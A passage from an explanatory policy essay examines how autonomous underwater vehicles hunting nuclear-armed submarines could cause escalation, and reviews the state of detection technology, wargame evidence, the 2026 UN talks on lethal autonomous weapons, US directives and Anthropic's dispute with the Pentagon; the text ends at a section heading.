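Governments could also escalate before a UUV has sunk anything. Klare asks whether a pack of autonomous submarine hunters might provoke the captain of a ballistic-missile submarine into launching its missiles before losing them. He also thinks Russia or China might feel pressure to launch if they detected swarms that seemed to threaten their second-strike forces.

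A captain usually can't make that decision alone. American crews, for example, need a code from outside the submarine to launch their ballistic missiles. Other navies may have different safeguards, and a government that feared losing contact with its submarines might loosen them in a crisis. Nuclear torpedoes can also be a danger. On 27 October 1962, during the Cuban Missile Crisis, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges to force the Soviet submarine B-59 to the surface, not knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. The Soviet crew had lost contact with Moscow and couldn't tell whether a war had started. According to one crew member's later account, the captain ordered his men to prepare the torpedo, and other officers, including Vasily Arkhipov, helped calm him down. Accounts differ about how close he came to firing.

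The American crews meant those practice charges as a signal to surface, and they stopped dropping them when the submarine surfaced. A kamikaze UUV has no equivalent of a practice charge, so a hunted crew that detected the vehicle would have good reason to think someone was trying to kill them.

Launching first makes sense for a government only if it believes that a nuclear attack is coming anyway and that it won't be able to retaliate afterwards. If either belief is wrong, it has started a nuclear war needlessly. The pressure to launch first would therefore be greatest on a country that has few nuclear weapons and keeps most of them at sea. A large nuclear power whose submarines were in danger could still rely on its other nuclear forces.

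Governments also have less drastic options, such as moving their submarines into protected waters or destroying the vehicles hunting them. They could also build weapons that are harder to stop. A different paper from RAND presents Russia's Poseidon, the nuclear-armed UUV, as such a weapon, one that could cross the ocean and retaliate even after an American first strike had destroyed the Kremlin. Poseidon may reassure Russia, but it also adds to the threat other countries face.

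The risk depends on whether a government believes its submarines are in danger. Altmann and Sauer point out that a country with the means to attempt a disarming strike could make its rival more nervous even if it had no interest in one, or no confidence that it would work. Defense One's *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War* (2018) reports that experts convened by RAND were similarly concerned that better intelligence analysis could convince countries that their nuclear forces were becoming vulnerable.

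### A submarine vanishes

Missile submarines on patrol listen for messages but rarely transmit, so a country might not notice the loss of one for days or weeks. The country would then have to find the wreck and work out whether an accident or an attack sank it, and a kamikaze strike destroys much of the evidence.

Horowitz thinks that ambiguity about where undersea systems are and what they carry can strengthen deterrence by making rivals cautious. That is plausible before an incident, but after the unexplained loss of a submarine, the same ambiguity could make a government suspect every rival that owns such systems. A third country might even sink a submarine in the hope that two nuclear powers would blame each other, although this would be very risky.

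Several submarines have sunk in circumstances that their owners found suspicious. In March 1968 the Soviet submarine K-129, a diesel-electric boat carrying nuclear missiles, sank in the Pacific with its whole crew. The Soviet navy searched for it but could not find it, while the Americans located the wreck using underwater microphones. Some Soviet officers believed that an American submarine had rammed it, which the United States denied. After the Kursk sank in 2000, senior Russian officers publicly blamed a collision with a foreign submarine until an official inquiry concluded that one of the Kursk's own torpedoes had exploded.

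Neither loss led to fighting, so governments can evidently suspect a rival of sinking a submarine without going to war. But both submarines sank in peacetime, and a collision would have been an accident. If a rival were known to have UUVs that could silently destroy submarines, a torpedo accident during a crisis could look like an attack.

### The attack that nobody can stop

A UUV that has not received word of a ceasefire is more dangerous when both sides have nuclear weapons. Suppose one side pulls its submarines back to signal that it wants to negotiate, the other side agrees to a pause, and one of its UUVs then sinks a returning submarine. The sinking would look like treachery to the government that had shown restraint.

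Laird describes a related problem, in which autonomous weapons programmed to exploit every opportunity treat an enemy's restraint as a chance to attack. His example requires fairly sophisticated software that can notice a change in the enemy's behaviour and misinterpret it, whereas the UUV needs only to keep following its original orders. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that ending a war could become significantly more complicated if combat becomes too fast for people and they hand operations over to machines. Even a very slow UUV could make a war harder to end, because it has no link to its commander.

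The Atlantic Council mentions the same limitation in its account of Aquatic Tiger, a two-day wargame about long-range autonomous underwater vehicles in a conflict over Taiwan. A delay in giving a vehicle new orders is much more serious if its task is to sink submarines than if it is only doing surveillance.

The government that launched the vehicles could warn its enemy that some were still at sea and that it couldn't recall them. The warning would be embarrassing, and the enemy might not believe it, but keeping quiet would be worse. Of the four routes, this one depends least on bad software, because a UUV could identify its target perfectly and still restart the war.

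### Can anyone find these submarines?

Much of the danger depends on how easily a navy could find ballistic-missile submarines. China's "Transparent Ocean" programme is the most ambitious known attempt to make submarines easier to find. Horowitz describes five layers:

- observatories and passive listening arrays on the seabed, connected by cables;
- relay buoys that can switch between satellite, mobile phone and acoustic links;
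- ships and aircraft;
- satellites that observe the ocean;
- AI software, which Chinese military writers call the "Deep Blue Brain", to combine all the data.

The aim is to detect an American submarine, follow it and pass its position to a weapon quickly enough for an attack. Horowitz considers a truly transparent ocean unlikely, even with AI. Both the sensors and the communications needed to make use of their readings have inherent limits. A seabed microphone may detect a submarine, but somebody still has to get the position to a UUV that has no radio link. In February 2026, Horowitz judged that the system was still in research and prototyping.

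Horowitz also describes Chinese work on quantum sensors. In April 2025, researchers reported that they had tested a drone-mounted magnetometer, which measures tiny changes in the magnetic field and might detect a passing submarine. But a submarine's magnetic field weakens roughly with the cube of distance, so the signal at twice the distance is only about an eighth as strong. Even an excellent sensor therefore has to come fairly close, and Horowitz thinks covering the Taiwan Strait or the South China Sea would require a huge network.

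The size of the search area makes an enormous difference. A standard formula for a random search gives the chance of finding a submarine as 1 − e^(−S/A), where S is the total area that the searchers sweep and A is the area where the submarine might be. Suppose that 100 UUVs each travel at 10 km/h and can detect a submarine up to 2 kilometres away on either side. In a day, each sweeps 4 × 10 × 24 = 960 square kilometres, so together they sweep 96,000. In a confined sea of 100,000 square kilometres, they have about a 62% chance of finding the submarine. In 5 million square kilometres of open ocean, they have about a 2% chance. (These numbers are invented, and the example ignores the submarine's own movement, which would bring it within range of more vehicles.)

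China's network would probably work best close to home, where the geography is favourable. Horowitz's main concern is American access to the waters inside the First Island Chain, which runs from Japan through Taiwan to the Philippines. Losing that access would be a serious problem for American attack submarines. American ballistic-missile submarines have little reason to go there, because their missiles can fly more than 7,000 kilometres.

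China's missile submarines may be in more danger. According to DW, they have to operate mainly in shallow waters near their bases on Hainan island, where enemy sensors can easily locate them. If so, Beijing might worry about American UUVs well before Washington had to worry about Chinese ones.

### The study that gave submarines a 5% chance

The most dramatic claim about finding submarines comes from a Chinese study that Meng Hao, an engineer at the China Helicopter Research and Development Institute, and colleagues published in *Electronics Optics & Control* in August 2025. The journalist who reported on China's robotic submarines in 2018 also publicised this study. Chen (2025) explains in *AI could cut a submarine's survival chance to 5%* that the researchers' system combines data from radar, underwater sensors and sonar buoys dropped by helicopters with water temperature and salinity measurements.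 It builds a live picture of what is happening under water and adjusts the search as the submarine moves.

DW adds that the system responds to zigzagging, decoys and drones, and turns its analysis into simple recommendations for the people running the search. The system located the target in about 95% of computer simulations. Chen writes that only one submarine in 20 would escape "detection and attack". That is a stronger claim, because a navy can find a submarine and still fail to sink it. The newspaper's subheading reverses the figure by describing the technology as preventing one submarine in 20 from escaping.

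A simulation is a reasonable way to compare search methods, but its results depend on the programmers' assumptions about how sound travels, how quiet the submarine is and what its captain does. The 95% figure also doesn't apply directly to the open ocean, because a helicopter can search only a limited area and the navy must first know roughly where to send it. If a navy had a 10% chance of searching the right area and a 95% chance of finding a submarine there, its overall chance of success would be 9.5%.

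Paul Schmitt, a naval warfare specialist affiliated with the US Naval War College, told DW that AI could improve submarine hunting by combining data from many sensors. But he considered a fully networked system optimistic for now, because the underwater environment is so complex and submarine designers keep responding to new detection methods. DW also suggests that publicity about the study may serve as psychological warfare. The result could still be true, but this possibility is a reason to want a test at sea against a crew that is trying to hide. The study is decent evidence that software can help search a limited area, but very weak evidence that missile submarines will soon be unable to hide.

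### How many submarines have to survive?

A country doesn't need every submarine to survive, because even one could retaliate. Suppose it has *n* submarines at sea, and an enemy trying to destroy them all at once finds each one with probability *p*. For simplicity, assume the enemy sinks every submarine it finds. If the searches are independent, the chance that it finds all of them is pⁿ, so the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pⁿ.

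If *p* is 0.5, a single submarine has a 50% chance of surviving. With four at sea, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. An enemy would be reckless to attack at those odds. If *p* were 0.95, as an uncritical reader of the Chinese study might assume, the chance that at least one survived would be only 19% with four submarines and 51% with 14.

The submarines' chances of being found may not be independent. Submarines of the same class have similar machinery, so an enemy that learned to recognise a faint noise from one might be able to find them all. Stolen codes or patrol plans could have the same effect. From the late 1960s until 1985, the American sailor John Walker and his associates sold the Soviet Union keys to the US Navy's encrypted communications.

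In all three cases in the table, any one submarine has a 50% chance of surviving. In the middle column, there is a 20% chance that the enemy has discovered a weakness that reveals every submarine. If it hasn't, it has a 37.5% chance of finding each submarine, independently of the others. The last column assumes that the submarines share all their weaknesses, so the enemy finds either all of them or none.

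| Submarines at sea | Independent | 20% chance of a shared weakness | All or none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 75% | 69% | 50% |
| 4 | 94% | 78% | 50% |
| 10 | 99.9% | 80% | 50% |

If there is a 20% chance that all the submarines share a weakness, adding more can't raise the chance that at least one survives above 80%. If they share all their weaknesses, adding more submarines doesn't help at all. A country worried about its deterrent might therefore gain more from varying its submarines' equipment and routes than from building another identical submarine.

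One-way UUVs probably couldn't destroy a whole fleet at once, because they are slow and hard to coordinate, but they could wear it down over a long war. If each submarine had a 10% chance of being sunk each month, it would have a 47% chance of being sunk within six months, close to the 50% in the example. The fleet's government would have time to think and negotiate, but it would also see its second-strike capability shrinking, and might not know whether the enemy intended to weaken that capability.

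### Speed, swarms and false alarms

Altmann and Sauer are most concerned about speed. If two countries deploy swarms of autonomous weapons close to each other in a crisis, neither can safely wait for a person to decide whether the other has attacked, so the software has to react within a fraction of a second. It might mistake the glint of the sun for a rocket flame, or misread a sudden movement, and fire. The other swarm would then react. Neither side could test how the swarms would interact in advance, because neither would have access to the other's software.

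Their evidence that algorithms can behave this way comes from commerce. In 2011 the pricing programs of two booksellers on Amazon reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook was priced at $23.7 million. On 6 May 2010 automated trading played an essential role in a sudden crash on the New York Stock Exchange, which ended after "circuit breakers" suspended high-speed trading. Two countries at war have no shared authority that can impose such a pause on both of them.

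During the Cold War, people often kept false alarms from escalating. American and Soviet warning systems produced several false reports of nuclear attack, caused in one case by sunlight on clouds and in another by a training tape. The people on duty checked and found that the reports were wrong. They had time to check because even a ballistic missile took 10 to 30 minutes to arrive.

Some supporters of autonomous weapons acknowledge the danger. The Arms Control Association quotes a US commission on military AI that expected these weapons to bring substantial benefits but warned that their unchecked use around the world "potentially risks unintended conflict escalation".

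The argument that autonomous weapons could act too fast for people to intervene is strong for swarms of aircraft or missiles, but a submarine hunt is far slower. People would have time to stop an underwater attack, but they couldn't because they would have no link to the vehicle. Both problems could arise together if the loss of a submarine set off a much faster exchange between autonomous weapons in the air.

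Altmann and Sauer add that autonomous swarms could encourage deliberate surprise attacks, because swarms are cheap and hard to defend against, and don't put the attacker's soldiers at risk. They limit their claim about escalation to conflicts in which both sides have such weapons.

### RAND's wargame

The best-known attempt to examine these dynamics is a wargame that Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at RAND described in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020). In a wargame, people play the governments or commanders in an invented conflict, and the organisers work out the results of their moves. This one was set in a future where China dominated East Asia, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to counter its power, and all four had AI and autonomous systems. Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that her team wanted to know whether decisions at machine speed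 would also lead to escalation at machine speed.

Japan's Sasakawa Peace Foundation has published an account of the moves. China, acting partly on advice from its AI, sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American players couldn't see the point, and the blockade failed. China then began unrestricted submarine operations, in which an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship sank. The United States and Japan sent forces to hunt the submarines, and China shot down their uncrewed aircraft. The American and Japanese players decided that China had gone too far and sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first human deaths in the game. China responded with a large missile attack on their fleets, which caused more casualties. The fleets withdrew, and the game ended with the United States considering an attack on China's aircraft carriers.

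Wong recalled that the first deaths "really raised the temperature". RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, and that machines would probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially those meant to calm a conflict. Its researchers thought escalation was least likely when people made the decisions and mostly machines were in harm's way, as on the American and Japanese side. They thought the most dangerous arrangement was to have machines make the decisions while people were in harm's way, and China's forces came closest to it.

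A kamikaze strike on a submarine fits the dangerous combination fairly well, since software chooses the target and people are in harm's way. However, the software belongs to the attacking country, while the people at risk are the enemy's crew.

But in the game, people decided to sink the crewed submarine in response to the loss of machines. This is evidence that machines can draw people into a conflict, and much weaker evidence that software will start one by itself. The game also ended without any use of nuclear weapons. The outcome of a single game depends heavily on who plays it, and another group might have stopped after the failed blockade.

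People can misjudge each other even when no AI is involved. In a simulation of amphibious warfare described in a U.S. Department of Defense document (2014), the Chinese side deliberately avoided American forces, not realising that its other attacks were already enough to bring the United States into the war. The American side then struck the Chinese mainland, which crossed China's red line. To test autonomous weapons fairly, researchers would play the same scenario many times with and without them and compare how often the conflict escalated.

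### When only machines are lost

There is also evidence that uncrewed systems can limit escalation. An article in War on the Rocks reports that, in experimental wargames, states already in a conflict could use drones or attack an enemy's drones without much risk of escalation. This is probably because a government can accept the loss of a machine more easily than the death of its citizens.

This finding fits what happened in June 2019, when Iran shot down a large American surveillance drone. President Trump approved a retaliatory strike and then called it off, saying that killing perhaps 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of an uncrewed aircraft. He would probably have found it much harder to hold back if the aircraft had carried a crew.

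The argument supports some uses of UUVs in submarine warfare. A navy that found a UUV following one of its missile submarines could destroy the vehicle without killing anyone, which is a much safer response than launching missiles. The owner might not complain, since that would mean admitting the vehicle was there. In RAND's game, though, the loss of uncrewed aircraft was one of the steps that led to the sinking of a crewed submarine, so a conflict can still escalate after only machines have been lost.

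The argument offers little reassurance about the kamikaze strike. The attacker loses a machine it expected to lose, while the victim may lose more than a hundred sailors and part of its nuclear force. The victim's government decides whether to retaliate, and the lack of a crew on the attacking machine gives it no reason to be lenient.

### Do robots make it easier to start a war?

Simmons-Edler and colleagues argue more broadly that autonomous weapons may lead leaders to start more wars. Leaders who start a war usually have to explain to their own public why soldiers are dying, and they face less political pressure if machines take the soldiers' place. More wars could result even if the weapons followed the law and harmed no more civilians than soldiers would. The effect gets worse as the weapons improve, because better machines can replace more people.

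According to the paper, a powerful country attacking a much weaker one would face less opposition at home because few of its own people would die. The weaker country, unable to inflict many military casualties, might retaliate with terrorism or assassination. Between countries of similar strength, the paper predicts more small conflicts that both sides think they can contain, some of which could grow into larger wars.

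Fewer deaths in each war might therefore not mean fewer deaths overall. If autonomous weapons halved the number of people killed in an average war but led to more than twice as many wars, the total would rise. Nobody has good enough data to estimate how many more wars there would be. Drone strikes offer some support for the idea that such weapons make wars more likely. A UN expert quoted by Altmann and Sauer thought drones had made it easier for states to use deadly force in other countries. But those strikes have mostly been against people who couldn't strike back with comparable weapons.

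Public opposition to casualties is also only one of the things that prevent wars. A leader thinking of sinking a Russian or American submarine should worry much more about how that country would respond than about the attacking crew, and using a UUV doesn't remove that danger. The argument is therefore more convincing for smaller steps, such as sending armed UUVs into disputed waters or ordering them to follow a rival's submarines. A government that wouldn't risk a crew on such a mission might risk a machine, particularly if it thought it could deny responsibility. The mission could then lead to escalation by any of the four routes, even if nobody had decided to attack a nuclear power.

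## What have governments agreed so far?

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, and governments have not committed to writing one. In September 2026 the members of the CCW agreed on a description of lethal autonomous weapons and on general principles for using them. In November they gave themselves two more years to turn these into an "instrument", without deciding whether it will be legally binding. Until then, a navy that wants a submarine-hunting UUV has to follow the existing law of war and its own government's policy.

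### How the talks work

CCW members decided in 2013 to hold informal talks on autonomous weapons. They set up the GGE in 2016 and have reconvened it every year since, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to write "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". An instrument could be a treaty, a political declaration or a set of guidelines, so governments could work on the same text whether or not they wanted a treaty. The group met for 30 days over the next three years, chaired by the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch.

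The CCW decides by consensus, so any member can block a proposal. Human Rights Watch's *Killer robots UN vote should spur treaty negotiations* (2024) names India, Israel, Russia and the United States as countries that have repeatedly done this to prevent treaty negotiations.

A reluctant state can also use the consensus rule to weaken a text, because the others may prefer deleting a sentence to losing the whole document. The group's December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), opened with the understanding that "nothing has reached consensus until everything has reached consensus". A government could therefore accept nearly every paragraph and still hold up the rest over one it disliked. The advantage of consensus is that the main military powers keep taking part, and India, Japan and South Korea all gave this as a reason for keeping the talks in the CCW.

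### What the experts adopted

The group adopted its final report on the evening of 4 September 2026, after In den Bosch had proposed to "stop the clock" on its last scheduled day. The United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* is an automatic transcript of a preparatory meeting the following week, at which he summarised the elements. They comprise:

- a characterisation of lethal autonomous weapon systems;
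- a statement that international humanitarian law applies to them, with related prohibitions and regulations;
- a requirement of control and human judgement, to make sure that their use complies with the law;
- measures to reduce risk throughout a weapon's life, which rest on a requirement that people can understand its use and likely effects in different circumstances;
- measures on responsibility and accountability.

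In den Bosch called this "a monumental result", but Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute.

The characterisation describes which weapons the elements apply to. A few hours before the group adopted it, In den Bosch read out his understanding that the wording covers systems based on what they are capable of doing, according to another United Nations transcript. The group had considered and rejected definitions based on a system's purpose or primary function. On this reading, a UUV that can select and attack submarines by itself is covered even if its makers designed it mainly for surveillance or laying mines.

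He also explained the phrase "specific group of targets", which apparently keeps some weapons outside the characterisation. The people planning or carrying out the attack must have picked the group themselves, for example a particular formation they have identified. If they give the weapon only a class of targets and it decides which members to attack, the characterisation still applies. It might therefore not cover a weapon ordered to sink the three submarines that left a certain port last night, but it would cover one ordered to sink any submarine of their class. This distinction is close to the one in the American directive, and it leaves the same problem of proving, days later, that the submarine the UUV has found is one of the three.

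The wording on human control seems weaker than in earlier drafts. In March the group was discussing "context appropriate human judgment and control", according to a Reuters report on ThePrint. During the last week, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged delegates to attach "human" to both "judgment" and "control". Several delegates describe the adopted phrase as "control and human judgment", which attaches "human" only to "judgment". The change may not matter much, since France's delegate understood the report to confirm that people exercise control over these systems. Italy's delegate added that they may do so "directly or indirectly". A navy could argue that a commander who sets a UUV's target profile, search area and time limit before launch controls it indirectly, even if nobody can contact it afterwards.

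Delegates also disagreed about how closely the report follows the two-tier approach, which would prohibit some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. France and Spain said it follows the approach. Cuba said the text failed to reflect the approach, among other concerns, and Brazil thought the group had weakened the prohibitions.

Most of what the group left out would matter for a submarine-hunting UUV:

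| Missing or unfinished | Raised by | What it could mean for the UUV |
|---|---|---|
| Predictability and reliability | Brazil and Cuba; Mexico on predictability | The navy would need to know how often the vehicle raises false alarms |
| Traceability | Brazil, Cuba, Mexico | Some record of the attack would have to survive the explosion |
| Reviews of modified systems | France, United States | A new library of submarine sounds might require a new legal review |
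| Limits on a system changing its own mission | France | The vehicle could not extend its search area or deadline by itself |
| A ban on weapons whose effects users can't anticipate or limit | Brazil | Long missions in busy waters might be unlawful |

Brazil described the last of these as an obligation that already follows from humanitarian law. If so, leaving it out makes the rule easier to dispute but doesn't make such weapons lawful.

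The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which promotes the law of war, recommends that a future treaty go further by prohibiting autonomous weapons that target people directly and restricting the others to targeting objects that are military by nature (ICRC, 2026). Neither addition would rule out the strike, because the UUV's target profile describes a machine rather than a person, and a submarine is military by nature.

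### Turkey's reservations

Turkey agreed to join the consensus but recorded a long list of understandings, which show how little some governments think they have accepted. Its delegate said the elements create no new legal obligations. Turkey takes "must" in the text to mean that each state must do what its existing obligations already require. Turkey hasn't joined Additional Protocol I, so it doesn't accept that it must review new weapons under that treaty's rules.

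Turkey also said that "control and human judgment" does not require constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use, and that a weapon may perform autonomous functions within mission parameters a person has already authorised. The delegate gave navigation and self-protection as examples, but the wording is broad enough to include an attack. If other governments read the elements the same way, they could claim to comply with them while sending a UUV to sea for weeks with permission to attack.

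Turkey, whose companies make autonomous-capable weapons such as the Kargu-2, opposed using the group's work as the basis for a binding treaty. Its delegate added that nothing in the report should require states to share source code or training data.

### The conference of November 2026

The GGE could only make recommendations. The CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, had the authority to decide what to do next. Before it opened, Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed that members start negotiating rules to prevent or limit killing by machines without human control, according to *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots*, an Associated Press report published by WFTV.

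Support for negotiations had grown during the year. Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) counted 76 states in favour by early September, 70 of them CCW parties. By the end of the conference, the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots counted more than 95 in favour of a treaty. The Ukrainian news site LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026) puts the number above 100. It lists Ukraine, which is at war and has a strong military interest in autonomy, among the countries that supported a protocol or were open to one.

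The September transcript, together with press reports from November, gives a fairly clear picture of where the main governments stood:

| Government | Binding rules? | What it wanted next |
|---|---|---|
| Russia | Opposed; it considers existing law enough | More discussion in the GGE, with each state free to choose its own form of human control |
| United States | Opposed; it also considers existing law enough | A multi-year mandate, expert subgroups and voluntary exchanges about national practice |
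| Israel | Opposed | No commitment to binding rules |
| China | Did not commit itself in September | A mandate acceptable to everyone, and further development of rules within the CCW |
| India | Did not call for them in September | More deliberation, without stigmatising new technology or creating parallel rules elsewhere |
| France and Germany | Willing to negotiate them | A negotiating mandate if possible, or a weaker one that could win consensus |
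| The seven proposing states | In favour | Negotiations straight away |

China's position is the least clear. In earlier papers to the GGE, it supported prohibiting "unacceptable" autonomous weapons but defined them very narrowly. To count as unacceptable, a weapon must, among other things, be impossible to stop once it has started and be able to learn by itself in ways that exceed human expectations. A UUV out of contact might meet the first condition, but a navy could avoid the second by not letting the software learn during the mission.

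Singapore's delegate gave a more moderate reason for caution, calling a binding treaty the "gold standard" but arguing that a premature one would do little if the states with the most advanced weapons did not join.

Russian objections over procedure forced the conference to cancel several formal meetings, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026), and negotiators reached a compromise only after four in the morning on Saturday 21 November. The procedural disputes also prevented members from formally reviewing the convention and its existing protocols, which was one purpose of the conference.

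The compromise gives the GGE a new mandate for 2027 and 2028. According to the Turkish news site Anews, the group will "elaborate" an instrument on how humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons, and in 2028 it will recommend the instrument's legal form. The United States had asked for five years, according to Head Topics' *Verhandlungen über Killer-Roboter*, a repost of a German news report, so the two-year limit was a gain for supporters of a treaty.

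A mandate to "negotiate" a binding protocol would have settled that delegates were writing a treaty. Under the new mandate to "elaborate", they can draft much the same text, but a government can spend two years improving it and then recommend making it voluntary. Any recommendation will probably need consensus too.

Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a "significant achievement". UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted a binding agreement by the end of 2026, and Nakamitsu said the path to one was "still open". The ICRC regretted a missed opportunity, and Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) accuses the countries of "kicking the can down the road". The outcome is a little better than that because it gives the group an agreed text to start from and a deadline, but it doesn't oblige any navy to change what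 it builds.

### Votes in the General Assembly

The UN General Assembly decides by majority, so a few states can't block a resolution there. Its First Committee, which handles disarmament, votes in the autumn, and the full Assembly votes again a few weeks later. In October 2026 the committee approved a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. Anews quoted the ICRC as saying that 163 states supported this call.

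| Vote on autonomous weapons | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full Assembly, 2 December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 |
| First Committee, 6 November 2025 | 156 | 5 | 8 |
| Full Assembly, 1 December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 |

The Assembly's figures come from the UN's records of the resolutions, UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024) and UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025). The committee's 2025 figure comes from Stop Killer Robots' *156 states support UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons* (2025). Fewer states tend to take part in the committee's vote than in the Assembly's, so the committee's 163 in October 2026 is best compared with its 156 in 2025, which suggests a small rise in support.

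An "instrument" can be voluntary, and a government that votes for negotiations may hope for a weak result. These votes therefore don't support the headline of the German report, which claims that 163 governments want a ban. The same reasons probably explain part of the gap between the 163 votes and the roughly 100 countries that wanted binding rules in Geneva. Another part arises because the Assembly has 193 members and the CCW only 128.

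General Assembly resolutions of this kind don't bind anyone either, but the Assembly could start treaty negotiations without the consent of every military power. Before the conference, Stop Killer Robots (2026) urged states to be ready to move forward and named the Assembly as a possible forum if consensus failed. Russia has resisted this for years. Its delegate said in the Foreign Ministry's *Statement by the Representative of the Delegation of the Russian Federation* (2024) that Russia had voted against the resolution two years running because it pursued an "unacceptable goal". In September 2026, Russia's delegate in Geneva called discussion in any forum other than the CCW counterproductive.

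### What American policy requires

The American directive on autonomous weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment", which is stricter than it may sound, but it doesn't ban the weapons. People can exercise this judgment before launch. It includes deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, and whether doing so would comply with the law of war. Nobody has to control the weapon by hand or approve each target.

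A new US autonomous weapon normally needs approval from three senior officials before formal development begins, and again before the military fields it. The vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the under secretary of defense for policy take part in both reviews, but the third official is different each time. The deputy secretary of defense can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

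The military must also test the weapon in realistic conditions, against an enemy that adapts, and show that it will complete its attacks within the time and area the commander intended. If the weapon can't do that, it must break off the attack or get further input from an operator. A submerged UUV usually can't contact an operator, so it would have to break off, which requires it to track its position and how long it has been there. Software changes that affect how the weapon operates, for instance through machine learning, require new tests. This requirement would help with updated sound libraries, an issue the GGE left for later.

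The 2023 directive still seems to be in force, but Congress has since added some oversight. The Pentagon must tell the defence committees within 30 days if it changes the directive, and must report to them every year until the end of 2029 on which lethal autonomous weapons it has approved and deployed. It must also notify Congress of any waiver. These rules don't let Congress veto a particular weapon, but they make it harder for the Pentagon to grant an exception in secret.

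The directive exempts mines, so a Hammerhead does not need these reviews but a UUV does, even though the same classifier error in either weapon could kill the same crew.

### Anthropic and the Pentagon

A dispute in early 2026 showed how permissive American policy is. Anthropic had supplied its Claude AI models to the Pentagon on terms that excluded mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted permission to use the models for any lawful purpose. When Anthropic refused in February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a supply-chain risk, which threatened its business with military contractors. Anthropic went to court.

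The company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, accepted that autonomous weapons might one day be important for national defence, but said that today's most advanced AI models weren't reliable enough to run them. The Pentagon argued that the law and its own policies should set the limits, and that a supplier shouldn't add others. This argument has some merit, because voters can replace a government but not a company's management. But since the directive allows fully autonomous weapons, Anthropic's terms would have ruled out something that official policy permits.

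The refusal didn't end military use of Claude. Mother Jones reported in November that the Pentagon was using it in the war against Iran. If Claude only helps people analyse intelligence, that use doesn't necessarily conflict with the limit Anthropic set.

A supplier's refusal would probably do little to prevent an autonomous strike on a submarine. The UUV needs software to recognise sounds and steer, which a navy could commission from an ordinary defence contractor. Liang's team in Harbin tested its vehicle in 2010, long before models like Claude existed.

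### Promises about nuclear weapons

In 2022 the United States, Britain and France committed to maintaining human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control the decision to use them. These are political promises with no means of checking compliance.

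In December 2025 the General Assembly adopted a resolution on AI in the command, control and communication systems of nuclear weapons. It calls for human control and oversight until states have eliminated nuclear weapons. A United Nations summary gives the vote as 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions. The nine opponents included the United States, Russia, Britain, France, North Korea and Israel, six of the nine states known or widely believed to have nuclear weapons. The American, British and French votes don't necessarily contradict their earlier promise, since a government can accept a principle and still object to a particular text. But they do show that nuclear powers prefer to make such promises on their own terms. Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that a committee passed a broader resolution on military AI in November by 166 votes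 to 5.

None of these promises would cover a kamikaze strike by a UUV with a conventional warhead on a nuclear-armed submarine. They concern a state's decision to use its own nuclear weapons and the systems that support that decision. A navy could therefore let software choose the submarine as a target without breaking these promises. Russia's Poseidon would be different if it carried a nuclear warhead, because launching it would be a decision to use a nuclear weapon.

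The promises could still help after such a strike. If the country that lost the submarine has kept people in charge of its nuclear forces, someone can wait, ask for an explanation and consider whether the attack was a mistake before making the difficult decision about how to respond. But no current agreement on AI requires that a person make the decision to attack the submarine.

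## Should such weapons be banned or regulated?

Proposals for autonomous weapons range from a ban on all of them to no new rules. Two options fall in between: the two-tier approach, which the ICRC and Stop Killer Robots support, and voluntary guidance on how to apply existing law. Most people who want new rules are trying to protect civilians on land. Their proposals can have odd results in the submarine case, where small differences in wording matter a lot.

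### A ban on all autonomous weapons

In 2019 about two dozen states wanted a CCW protocol banning fully autonomous weapons, according to Klare. Supporters thought only a complete ban would prevent violations of humanitarian law, and that it would also help prevent unintended escalation. Opponents replied that engineers could make the weapons intelligent enough to follow the law.

Even if that reply is right, it doesn't address escalation. A ballistic-missile submarine is a lawful target in wartime, so a UUV could sink one while complying fully with humanitarian law and still escalate the war. Escalation is therefore the better argument for a ban in the submarine case, although the humanitarian argument may be better on land.

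A total ban would cover the Phalanx gun as well as a UUV that picks its own targets. Depending on how the drafters treated mines, it could also cover the Hammerhead. Navies won't give up a gun that protects hundreds of sailors from missiles, so a realistic ban needs exceptions. An exception for "defensive" weapons would be too broad, because a navy could describe a UUV lying in wait outside its own harbour as defensive. Exempting only attacks on targets with nobody aboard, such as missiles, would keep the ban on autonomous attacks against crewed submarines.

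A ban on weapons that choose their own targets would rule out long missions in which a vehicle attacks whatever it finds, but not every strike that could lead to nuclear war. A commander could still send a UUV to sink a particular submarine that the navy was tracking. The victim's government might react as it would to an attack by an autonomous weapon, since it couldn't tell whether a person or a program had selected the target.

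### The two-tier approach

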